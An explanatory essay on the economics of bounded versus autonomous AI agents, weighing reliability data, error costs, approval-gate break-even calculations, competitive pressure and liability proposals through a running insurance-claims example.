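# Reliability, liability and auditability as market forces favoring bounded AI systems

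## What bounded AI is, and how an AI error becomes a cost

Bounded AI is an AI system whose developer or owner deliberately limits its tasks, steps, permissions or right to act without approval. An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions toward a goal with little or no human approval. A bank uses bounded AI if it has a language model summarize loan files for its staff. If the bank lets the same model read the file, make the decision and release the money, it uses an autonomous agent.

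Writers on AI disagree about whether the market will favor bounded or autonomous systems. Some expect regulated industries, corporate buyers and insurers to prefer bounded systems, because errors, lawsuits and compliance failures cost them more than autonomy saves. Others expect this preference to fade as agents improve, or expect law and insurance to make autonomous agents acceptable. Much of the dispute is about how often agents make mistakes, how soon anyone notices the mistakes, and who pays for them.

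### The dials that bound a system

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting. It divides an agent into four parts: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools the model can use, and the environment it runs in. Most of the limits that make a system bounded are outside the model, so a firm can tighten or loosen them without retraining it.

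The broadest limit a firm can set on an AI system is the scope of its task, which could be answering questions about invoices or running the whole billing process. The firm can also fix the workflow in advance or leave it to the agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) reports interviews with 20 teams that run agents in real organizations. One team's agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent has some freedom within each stage but can't change their order. A firm can also cap the number of steps an agent takes before a person looks at the work, and many firms set that cap low.

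Permissions determine what an agent can access and change. One team gives its agent read-only access to a live software system, so the agent can write a bug report but can't change the system. Other teams let an agent make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where automatic checks run before anything reaches the real system. An approval gate stops a system until a person accepts or rejects its proposed action. Anthropic's products let a user set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. A gate can also cover a whole plan, which spares the user dozens of prompts.

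Logging is an unusual way to bound an AI system, because a log doesn't restrain the system while it acts. Logs matter afterwards, for auditability, which is the degree to which an outsider can establish what the system did, on what inputs, under whose authority and why. Without logs, the outsider has very little evidence to work from.

These settings can be changed separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but has high autonomy because it runs all day unsupervised. An agent with many tools has little autonomy if it must ask before each action. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make independently of the model's capability.

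### One model, three deployments

Suppose an insurance company buys access to a model to handle household claims. A customer claims $4,000 for a floor ruined by a burst pipe. The company could deploy the same model in at least three ways.

| Dial | Drafting tool | Gated agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Summarizes the file, drafts a letter | Prepares the whole claim for decision | Settles the claim |
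| Workflow | Employee chooses each step | Fixed: coverage, damage, fraud check, proposal | Agent chooses the steps |
| Steps before a person looks | One | Four | No limit |
| Permissions | Read only | Read; pay after approval | Read, write and pay |
| Approval gate | None needed, since the employee acts | Before any payment or refusal | None |
| Log | Draft and final letter | Each step and the approver's name | Each action |

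Suppose the model misses a clause that caps floor damage at $2,500. With the drafting tool, the wrong figure appears in a draft on an adjuster's screen. With the gated agent, a $4,000 payment waits in a queue, and the supervisor will catch the error if they open the policy but not if they just click "approve". The autonomous agent has already sent the money. The model makes the same mistake each time, but the settings around it determine how far the mistake gets before a person can catch it.

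They also decided how hard it is to take back. Reversibility is how fully and cheaply one can undo an action's effects. A draft letter is far more reversible than a bank transfer. In its guidance on agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, along with the scope of the agent's actions and its level of autonomy.

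### Reliability and capability

Capability here means the hardest task a system can do once. Reliability is how consistently it behaves correctly over repeated use. An insurer cares about both, but it needs to know the system's reliability to predict what will happen over ten thousand claims.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured the two separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on a set of general assistant tasks and a set of airline customer-service tasks. One of their scores measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. The score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four of the five succeed.

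On this and related measures, two years of new models brought small gains in reliability, while accuracy rose a good deal more. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Recent models did break the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often, and they judged their own chances of success better. These results come from only two benchmarks, and developers have released stronger models since, so the gap between accuracy and reliability may well have changed in size. The two are still distinct. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

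### How small errors compound

Long tasks make the problem worse, at least on paper. Say an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, errors strike independently, and any single error ruins the task. The chance that *n* steps all succeed is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. At 99% per step:

- 10 steps all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 90%.
- 100 steps all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%.

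*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes a more optimistic result of the same calculation, that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can finish. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, the longest task it can finish with success rate *s* is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9%, a gain that would barely show on a test of single steps, it has an even chance of finishing 693. But if a buyer requires 99% success on the whole task, the weaker agent can be trusted with only one step and the stronger one with ten.

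Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a version of this model fitted real data reasonably well. The data came from METR, which tests AI agents on software tasks and measures each task by how long it takes a human expert. In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of under two minutes.

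Real agents depart from this model in several ways. One is that their failures cluster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a related count, in which every run had the same result in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. If an agent always fails on water damage claims with two overlapping policies, the firm can send those claims to people, but until it spots the pattern, the agent will get every one of them wrong.

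An error can also lead to more errors within the same task. Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in models' records of their own earlier work and found that the models then made more mistakes, though models that reason at length before answering did not. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes agents running a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered, which an average success rate would not show.

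An insurer would want very high success rates before it removed the gate, but nobody has a good estimate of how long a task agents can do at 99% reliability. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis suggested that the risk of failure falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao disputes the inference. If some tasks are harder than others, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, and the average curve will flatten even though no individual task gets safer along the way. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ twentyfold on the length of task agents can do at 99% reliability.

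### When agents repair their own errors

The compounding calculation also assumes that agents never fix their own errors, which is false. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that browsed websites and edited documents, and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without help. *LH-Bench* (2026) reports a repair rate of 70% for coding agents that turned visual designs into web pages. Those agents fixed over 85% of errors when the software returned a precise message about what was wrong, but 17% when they faced an ambiguous configuration problem.

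*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) reported much lower recovery rates. It collected 129 uncorrected errors that had changed a record or setting, then ran 12 models from the point just after each one. The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases unaided and 27% with written guidance on the repair. One reason is that such errors usually look like successes. For example, an agent that switches on roaming for the wrong phone line gets a message confirming that roaming is on. Full recovery meant undoing the error without damaging anything else, finishing the task and, in tasks with a live customer, telling the customer what had happened. This test was stricter than those in the other studies, and most models were given another model's error, so the percentages are not directly comparable. In one environment, 40 of the 84 runs that passed as successful had left the original error in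 place, in some cases a duplicate payment. For 15 of the 129 errors, no available action could have fixed the damage.

By a rough calculation, if the agent that errs on 1% of steps fully repairs half its errors, its chance of finishing 100 steps with no unrepaired error rises from 37% to about 61%. If it repairs 16%, the chance is about 43%. Claims handling is probably nearer the lower repair rate, because a payment system will confirm a transfer of $4,000 just as it would one of $2,500.

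### From error to cost

The overpaid floor costs the insurer $1,500, plus staff time if anyone tries to recover the money. Repair is the simplest route from an error to a cost, but this cost is easy to miss because a customer who receives too much has little reason to complain. If the agent overpays by that amount on 1% of 10,000 claims a year, the company loses $150,000 and may not know why. Pan and colleagues found that the team behind the agent that seeks insurers' approval for treatment also learns of some errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation.

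An error in the other direction, where the agent wrongly refuses the claim, draws more attention. The company may lose the customer and her future premiums. She may also demand compensation, which raises the question of liability, a legal duty to pay for harm caused. A regulator that hears of many such refusals may fine the company. It may also ask for evidence of validation, meaning documented testing that the system performs as its stated use requires, and for records detailed enough to reconstruct individual decisions. A company that has neither can't show which refusals were correct, so it is in trouble even over those.

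Insurance spreads some of these losses, but it can also add to the cost of an error. After a claim, the firm's own insurer may charge a higher premium or add an exclusion, a clause saying that the policy does not pay for a given kind of loss. Finally, management may halt the project, wasting the money already spent on it and giving up the savings it was supposed to bring.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of measurement methods, describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. A firm that knows only its error rate therefore knows little about its likely losses. The firm also bears verification cost, which is the time and money needed to find out whether an output or action is correct. A gate incurs this cost on good proposals as well as bad ones, so it is worthwhile only where the losses it prevents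 exceed the total cost of checking.

### Who pays whom

The deploying firm, here the insurance company, pays the developer to use the model and earns its money from customers. When the agent errs, the customer normally turns to the firm, because her contract is with the firm, and the regulator can fine it or order changes. The firm can ask its own insurer, here another insurance company, to reimburse whatever its policy covers. It can also try to recover money from the developer, as far as their contract and the law allow.

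The firm that chose an AI system's settings is usually the first to pay for its errors, even when the fault began in someone else's model. Singapore's guidance on agents takes the same position. According to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary, compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them.

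## The case that the market rewards bounded AI

A firm that pays for an AI system's errors has a reason to limit what the system can do. Some writers, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect this incentive to shape the whole market. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people and organizations keep control of it. They expect market forces to be the main reason people keep control, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

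Narayanan and Kapoor don't lay the argument out step by step, but a full version needs five premises:

1. In many uses, a rare error costs more than many successes earn.
2. The firm that deploys the system bears much of that cost.
3. Limiting the system cuts the cost of errors by more than it cuts the value of the output.
4. Buyers can tell bounded products from unbounded ones.
5. Vendors therefore compete to supply bounded products.

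### Rare errors and ordinary savings

Suppose the insurance company's autonomous agent saves $10 of staff time on each household claim but overpays 1% of claims by $1,500. Over 10,000 claims, it saves $100,000 and loses $150,000, so the company would be better off without it, even though it is right 99% of the time. In general, an agent that errs with probability *p* loses money whenever an error costs more than 1/*p* times what each use saves, which is 100 times at an error rate of 1%.

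The premise holds, then, only if the loss from an error is large compared with the ordinary gain, and that depends on the task. In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, an article for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Reeve and Behrens divide business tasks into "discovery" and "trust" tasks. Discovery tasks include much creative work and research, where a team can throw away most of an AI system's suggestions and still profit from the few good ones. Trust tasks include credit assessments and financial advice to customers, where even a small error can be disastrous. Reeve and Behrens recommend narrow workflows and human oversight only for trust tasks, so on their account a large part of office work has little need for bounded AI.

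Narayanan and Kapoor offer evidence that serious errors slow adoption. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old statistical models, and newer methods were rare or absent. They argue that a major reason is that testers can't anticipate everything that might go wrong with a complex model. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made.

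The same essay describes several other possible causes of the lag: organizations change slowly, much of their knowledge is unwritten, and regulation forbids some uses outright. Narayanan and Kapoor say the reasons for the lag need more study. Their evidence fits the premise, but it doesn't separate the consequences of errors from the other causes of delay.

Rabanser and colleagues leave their safety score out of their overall measure of reliability because averages can hide rare catastrophes. The score multiplies the probability of a rule violation by its average severity. Industries with a long history of accidents set targets for how often catastrophes occur. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

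### Whose loss it is

A firm has little reason to prevent losses that fall on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and list American industries that competed by neglecting safety, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. Those firms could leave the cost of accidents to their workers and customers, who had trouble judging the danger in advance. They say this competition ended once regulation made the firms pay. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market incentives to be adequate in many cases, with regulation filling the gaps.

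The premise therefore depends on someone tracing the harm to the firm and holding it accountable. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds cause, and companies have arguably given too little attention to safety when designing them.

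The insurance company's claims agent can make both kinds of error, overpaying a claim or refusing a valid one. An overpayment costs the company money, but if the agent wrongly refuses a $2,500 claim and the customer gives up, the company saves $2,500. A company that cared only about its own losses might check payments but not refusals, unless enough customers complained, sued or went to the regulator. The market then rewards a bounded system whose limits protect the company but not its customers.

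### What limits save and what they cost

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued that limiting what each AI system can do need not reduce output much. He proposed that a large collection of separate services could do everything that a single, general, self-improving agent could do. He was responding to the common assumption that the most advanced AI would be such an agent. Customers want a translation, a spacecraft design or a medical treatment, and no single service needs every ability. A translation service, for example, doesn't need the ability to develop new AI systems, so leaving that ability out makes its translations no worse.

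Drexler also argues that developers can test a product extensively before release if it is stable and has a specific purpose. If they build it from separate components, they can test each one, reuse those that work and find the source of a fault more easily. For some kinds of work, he expects oversight to improve the product as well. An engineering design system, for example, has to find out what its users want, so their questions and corrections are part of the design process.

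This supports limits on scope much better than it supports approval gates. Drexler was comparing specialized services with self-modifying general agents, and he counted stable, task-focused agents among the services. An agent that only settles household claims, and does so without human approval, would fit his model. He also conceded that general agents might be built even if the practical incentives are weak, because so many people want to build one that someone probably will unless others actively prevent it.

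Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptical of having a person review every action an AI system takes. They argue that this usually removes so much of the benefit of automation that the reviewer becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor takes the business. They prefer limits that preserve more of that benefit. A firm can give a system only the permissions its task requires, make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. It can also monitor the system and call in a person only when something looks wrong. The claim that the market rewards bounded AI is most plausible for limits like these, which don't interrupt routine work.

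Pan and colleagues are more hopeful about human approval. They conclude from interviews and a survey that teams knowingly give up some capability for control, and they tentatively suggest that human oversight "has a potential to endure as a deliberate design principle". But the teams use human review partly because they lack good automatic ways to check an agent's work, and that reason would weaken if such checks improved. The study also covers what teams built and does not compare the profits of bounded systems with those of freer ones.

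### When an approval gate pays

A simple calculation shows when a gate is worth its cost. Suppose an agent's proposed action is wrong with probability *p*, and an error that goes through costs the firm *L*. Without a gate, the firm expects to lose *p* × *L* per action. With one, a reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, and the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The firm also pays *r* for the review and *w* for the delay on every action. If correcting a caught error costs next to nothing, the gate pays when

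*p* × *d* × *L* > *r* + *w*.

Suppose an agent errs on 1% of actions, a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, and review and delay together cost $8 per action. Review then saves money on average if an uncaught error would cost more than $8 / (0.01 × 0.8), or $1,000. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, that threshold rises to $10,000.

The $1,500 overpayment lies between these figures, so the insurance company should prefer the gate to no gate at the higher error rate and remove it at the lower one. The case for bounded AI is strong while agents make frequent mistakes, because a gate is worth its cost even on fairly small transactions, but it weakens as agents improve. If an error would cost $1 million, however, the gate is worth its cost until the error rate falls below 0.001%, or one action in 100,000.

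A careless reviewer also weakens the case. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, the break-even loss at a 1% error rate is $8,000, and the gate on the household claims costs more than it saves. Only the firm's own share of the loss counts toward break-even, and that share is smaller when customers or an insurer bear the rest.

Delay matters little in most of the deployments that Pan and colleagues surveyed, where users can wait minutes for a result, but it would ruin an agent that talks to customers by phone. Drexler applied similar reasoning to competition between states and firms. In missile defense and high-frequency trading, speed matters so much that people will hand the decisions to machines. Strategic planning is slower and has higher stakes, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also propose several excellent options for a person to choose from. He therefore expects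 senior decision makers to keep their authority without losing much by doing so.

The formula compares a gate with no gate, and both options can lose money. The table continues the example of 10,000 claims, in which the company saves $100,000 in staff time before the costs shown. The last row assumes the company can identify in advance a tenth of the claims that contains 60% of the errors.

| Claims that a person reviews | Cost of review and delay | Loss from uncaught errors | Net result |
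|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $150,000 | −$50,000 |
| All | $80,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| Riskiest 10% | $8,000 | $78,000 | +$14,000 |

Reviewing every claim is better than reviewing none, but it uses up most of the savings. Reeve and Behrens also argue that in most business processes, a firm has to check every output if reliability is below 99%, and the efficiency gain disappears. Only selective review makes a profit here, although it lets through more errors than full review.

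A selective gate works only if the firm can predict where the agent will fail. If the failures are random, the firm has to check every action. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published on the blog AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan reported that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined separated predictable failures from random ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore test whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. A firm could use that difference to decide which actions to review.

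Narayanan argues that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person. A hospital could automate a high-stakes task with software built only for that task, or use a general agent with a person in charge. He is describing present agents and hopes they will become more reliable. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay likewise predicts that organizations will trust a system with consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. Both views are compatible with gates disappearing from one task after another as error rates fall.

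### What buyers can see

Buyers can reward a bounded product only if they can recognize one. Some limits are easy to check. A company's engineers can confirm that an agent has read-only access or can't send a payment without approval. It is much harder to find out how often the agent makes errors on the company's own work, or how many errors a busy reviewer will catch. Whether the limits are worth paying for depends on both numbers.

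Buyers may not learn much from vendors' own accounts of how autonomous their systems are. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues (2026) examined Google's announcement that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long. Google wrote that the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but it didn't define that standard or make clear whether anyone had approved actions, restarted agents by hand or fixed anything. It released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders couldn't establish how autonomous the agents had been. Google had an interest in making its agents look independent, but a vendor selling to a cautious bank could be just as vague about how much control its customers have.

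Reeve and Behrens advise companies to avoid vendors who won't let them test a product on their own data, refuse to discuss how it might fail, or can't supply clear measures of success. A large bank can insist on these conditions before it signs. A small firm probably has less bargaining power and fewer people to run the tests, so it may have to rely on a demonstration. An agent that does everything by itself makes a better demonstration than one that keeps stopping to ask. Drexler raised a related worry, that competition for market share can favor products with a harmful appeal, much as it favors news that spreads widely whether or not it is true.

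### Whether vendors follow

Even if buyers prefer bounded products and can recognize them, vendors will build them only if it is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of a market that rewarded caution is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded conservatively and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped cause these outcomes. They also describe Tesla as aggressive, but it was still facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote, and they left its case open.

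Four companies are a small sample, and a regulator took away Cruise's license, so buyers' preferences explain only part of the result. Vendors of AI agents for office work show less sign of specializing. Narayanan complained in his talk that the industry still doesn't distinguish between agents meant to work with a person and agents meant to work alone, even though the second kind needs far more consistency. A customer can often turn the first kind into the second just by running it unattended.

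The self-driving example also supports a slightly different conclusion from the paper's. Waymo was the most careful of the four companies and did best, but it sold autonomy. Its cars carry passengers with no human driver, and nobody approves each turn. Its customers seem to have rewarded safety, which a vendor can provide by limiting a system or by making it reliable enough to need fewer limits.

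## The case that autonomy wins, and the case that it can be made accountable

If customers reward safety more than limits on an AI system's autonomy, as Waymo's seem to, those limits may not last. Some writers expect competition to remove them as machines improve. Others think buyers mainly want a person or company to take responsibility for an AI system's errors, and that a firm could let an agent act freely once someone does.

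### From advice to action

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, is the classic statement of the first argument. It responds to an idea from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had pointed out that most software first works out which action would score best, and then either displays that action or carries it out. Google Maps, for example, displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. If these steps can be separated, people can use a very capable AI system as a "tool" that only advises, and keep the decisions for themselves. A tool in this sense is a tightly bounded system, like the one that drafts letters for the insurance company's staff.

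Gwern objects that people rarely want advice for its own sake. A driver wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. He also argues that systems that act learn better. AlphaGo, a Go program, began by predicting the moves in records of human games, which made it as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that no human record contained. Experts avoid the worst blunders, so a system trained only on their games hasn't learned how to respond to them. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so with enough training it should be at least as good as a tool at any task.

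Drexler's case for limits assumed that leaving an ability out of a service needn't make the service worse. If Gwern is right, a system that never acts will also be less intelligent. But AlphaGo learned by playing games in which losing did no harm, and it could then have advised a human player well. A developer could likewise train a claims agent on simulated claims, and the insurance company could then require approval before it acts. The argument about learning is therefore a strong reason for developers to train models by letting them act, but a much weaker reason for the insurance company to let them act alone.

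### Waiting for people

Gwern's economic argument applies even if the gated and ungated systems are equally intelligent. It relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process take up a larger share of the total time as the other parts get faster.

Suppose the insurance company's agent prepares a claim in 15 minutes and a supervisor then spends five minutes checking it. If a new model makes the agent ten times as fast, preparation takes 90 seconds, but the whole process still takes six and a half minutes. The supervisor's share of the time rises from 25% to 77%. Even an instantaneous agent could make the process only four times as fast if the supervisor still spent five minutes on each claim.

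For a burst pipe, a delay of a few minutes hardly matters, and the company can hire more supervisors if claims pile up, but their wages are the bigger problem. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long the outcome takes to show. They also expect good reviewers to become scarcer, because automation removes the junior work in which people learn to judge. They call the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, "dynamically unstable".

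*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) uses a model to compare AI that can work by itself with AI that can only advise people. In the model, autonomous AI leads to higher total output, but advisory AI benefits the least knowledgeable workers more. The output result does not account for liability for errors.

Reviewers can also make the results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a program's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but players later picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI weakens the skills an overseer needs.

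These points challenge the premise that a limit prevents more losses from errors than it causes in lost output, though some are stronger than others. For example, if delay costs nothing, an agent that is faster but no more reliable does not change the gate's costs or benefits.

### The rival without a gate

A cautious firm might keep its gate even after it stops paying for itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that such firms will be at a significant disadvantage and may become uncompetitive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly predicts that companies will replace human managers with AI, even if nobody wants to surrender authority, because refusing "courts immediate economic disadvantage".

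Suppose the insurance company's agent now errs on 0.1% of claims, and each error costs $1,500. With the gate in place, the company loses $8.30 per claim to review, delay and uncaught errors. A rival with the same agent and no gate loses $1.50 per claim to errors, so it can cut its premiums and take the company's customers.

The rival can sometimes undercut the company even if the agent is bad. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of claims, and each error delays emergency drying and causes $1,500 of mold damage, a third of which the insurer pays. The reviewer catches 80% of errors, as before.

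| Average cost per claim | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| To the insurer, including review and delay | $5 | $9 |
| To customers | $10 | $2 |
| Total | $15 | $11 |

The gate costs less overall, but the insurer without one has lower costs and can charge less. The premise that the deploying firm bears much of the cost of its errors therefore does not hold here. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar problem in employment, where a firm keeps all the savings from replacing its workers while much of the lost consumer spending hurts its rivals.

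Catalini and colleagues express the problem as a choice of budget. The firm spends *B* on verification so as to minimize

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ* × (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*(*B*)) × *L*.

Here *C*(*B*) is the cost of verification, *L* is the amount of work agents do, and *s*(*B*) is the share of it that the firm can verify. *τ* measures how closely the agents' behavior matches what people intended, and *ℓ* is the price the firm pays for each unit of harm. The best verification budget rises with *L* and *ℓ* and falls as *τ* rises. As *ℓ* approaches zero, the best budget shrinks to the minimum, however much harm the agents do to other people.

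Catalini and colleagues also predict what economists call a market for lemons. Buyers who can't tell verified work from unchecked work won't pay extra for verification, so careful sellers lose business to cheaper ones. If they are right, vendors have no reason to compete to supply safer products.

The boldest recent case for autonomy comes from Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) accepts that AI will assist workers for now, because its abilities are limited, but predicts that systems that replace workers will win in the long run. It argues that a person has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) rejects the claim that this outcome is inevitable and argues that people can choose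 which technologies to develop first.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in the prediction, but its essay contains a useful test. Barnett and colleagues say that a society can easily restrain a technology if it has a substitute, as coal and gas were for nuclear power, that works about as well and costs little more. A gated agent is a close substitute for an ungated one wherever review costs little compared with the stakes. Their reasoning implies that gates could last for decades on million-dollar decisions but disappear from household claims.

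### When a careless firm fails in public

Competition can also destroy a firm that stops requiring human approval too early. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost over $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software, and outside investors had to rescue it. Gwern finds the disaster unsurprising because a high-frequency trading firm could not keep many people in the loop and stay profitable. Other firms went on trading by machine after Knight's loss, just as Waymo kept its cars driverless after Cruise's failure. Public failure can give firms a strong incentive to be reliable without giving them much reason to ask for approval.

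The punishment may also come too late to help careful competitors. At the 0.1% error rate, the rival without a gate saves $6.80 per claim, or $68,000 a year on 10,000 claims. Suppose it also runs a 2% risk each year of a scandal that would cost it $5 million, and that a gate would prevent four fifths of such scandals. The gate would then save an average of $80,000 a year in scandal losses alone, so dropping it is a mistake. But the rival has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a scandal, and until one happens it will look like the better-run company. Catalini and colleagues expect this pattern in lightly regulated markets, where firms ship first and add verification after lawsuits or a collapse in reputation.

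Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Some legal obstacles could weaken as agents improve. The law allows company directors to rely on subordinates they have good reason to trust, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that this could extend to software. If an AI system were better than human tax specialists, directors could probably meet their duties without paying a person to check its work.

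### Someone who answers for the agent

Supporters of accountable autonomy want firms to be able to treat an AI agent much as an insurance company treats a plumber it sends to fix a pipe. The company checks that he is licensed and insured, and it knows whom to bill if he floods the kitchen, but nobody there approves each step of the repair.

Catalini holds both this view and the pessimistic one about human review. In MIT Sloan's summary of the research, he argues that calls to restrict AI to assisting people are unlikely to survive competition, and that it's more realistic to build verification into how firms use it. In the paper, he and his coauthors predict that once harm has a price, vendors will stop competing on what their agents can do and instead sell an "indemnified outcome", a result with a promise to pay if it is wrong. A vendor might settle the insurance company's claims for a fixed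 fee and reimburse it for every overpayment.

A guarantee is worth little unless the buyer knows who gave it and what the agent was allowed to do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that leading banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer authorized. A better record of that authorization might lead banks to admit those agents without making them less autonomous.

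Such records could be hard to produce. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner who lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant recruits many agents from several developers, and three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection. The paper proposes an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Each official act would carry the company's digital certificate, so an injured person could trace the act to a named company with assets and known owners.

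The economist Shruti Rajagopalan thinks legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. According to the abstract of her paper in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), five liability doctrines fail when an agent has no identifiable developer or deployer, because there is nobody to hold liable. She would borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and trucks, which require registration and proof that the operator can pay, and let authorities suspend the activity. Arbel and colleagues disagree that human accountability is enough. They argue that an agent's owner often can't foresee or control what it does, so the law should also threaten the resources the agent needs to reach its goals.

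Logs would make it possible to check whether an agent kept the promises made about its behavior. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a working system that records the requests an agent sends to other software, compares them with those promises, and pays out automatically from a reserve if it finds a breach. Across three benchmarks, it detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, so it would have paid nothing in more than a third of those runs. Rollback, or restoring the state before an error, would reduce losses, but only for reversible actions.

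On this view, errors are expensive and someone should pay for them, but limits are not the only sensible response. Still, a vendor that refunds every overpayment has the same reason to install a gate as the insurance company had. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers of an A-corp to grant narrow permissions to the agents under them, to avoid losing the company's assets. Accountability therefore changes who chooses the limits, but how tight they are will still depend on how often the agent fails.

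### Harm that compensation does not reach

Compensation works badly if the harm exceeds what the responsible company owns. Suppose an A-corp with $1 million in assets has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $5,000 a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $100. It would refuse to spend $1,000 on a precaution that removed the risk. If the damage occurred, the victims would recover 2% of their losses. Larger reserves would help, but they can't restore a life.

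An outside insurer could add money, but GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that agents are becoming harder to insure because their capabilities appear to be outpacing their reliability. Many agents also run on the same few models, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once, which is much harder to insure than thousands of unrelated accidents.

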